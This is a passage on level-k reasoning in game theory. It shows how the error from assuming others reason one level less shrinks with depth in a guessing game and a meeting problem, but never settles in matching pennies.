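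The mistake also matters less in games where further reasoning makes less and less difference. In the guessing game, a level-1 player expects an average of 50, but other level-1 players guess 33, an error of 17. A level-6 player expects 6.6, but other level-6 players guess 4.4, an error of 2.2. In the meeting problem, Ann at depth 5 expects Bob to choose the café with probability 97.5%, and if he is also at depth 5, the true probability is 98.9%. In both games, a moderately deep player plays almost as an unlimited one would. In matching pennies, however, the moves repeat every four levels and never settle, so no finite depth approximates unlimited reasoning well.
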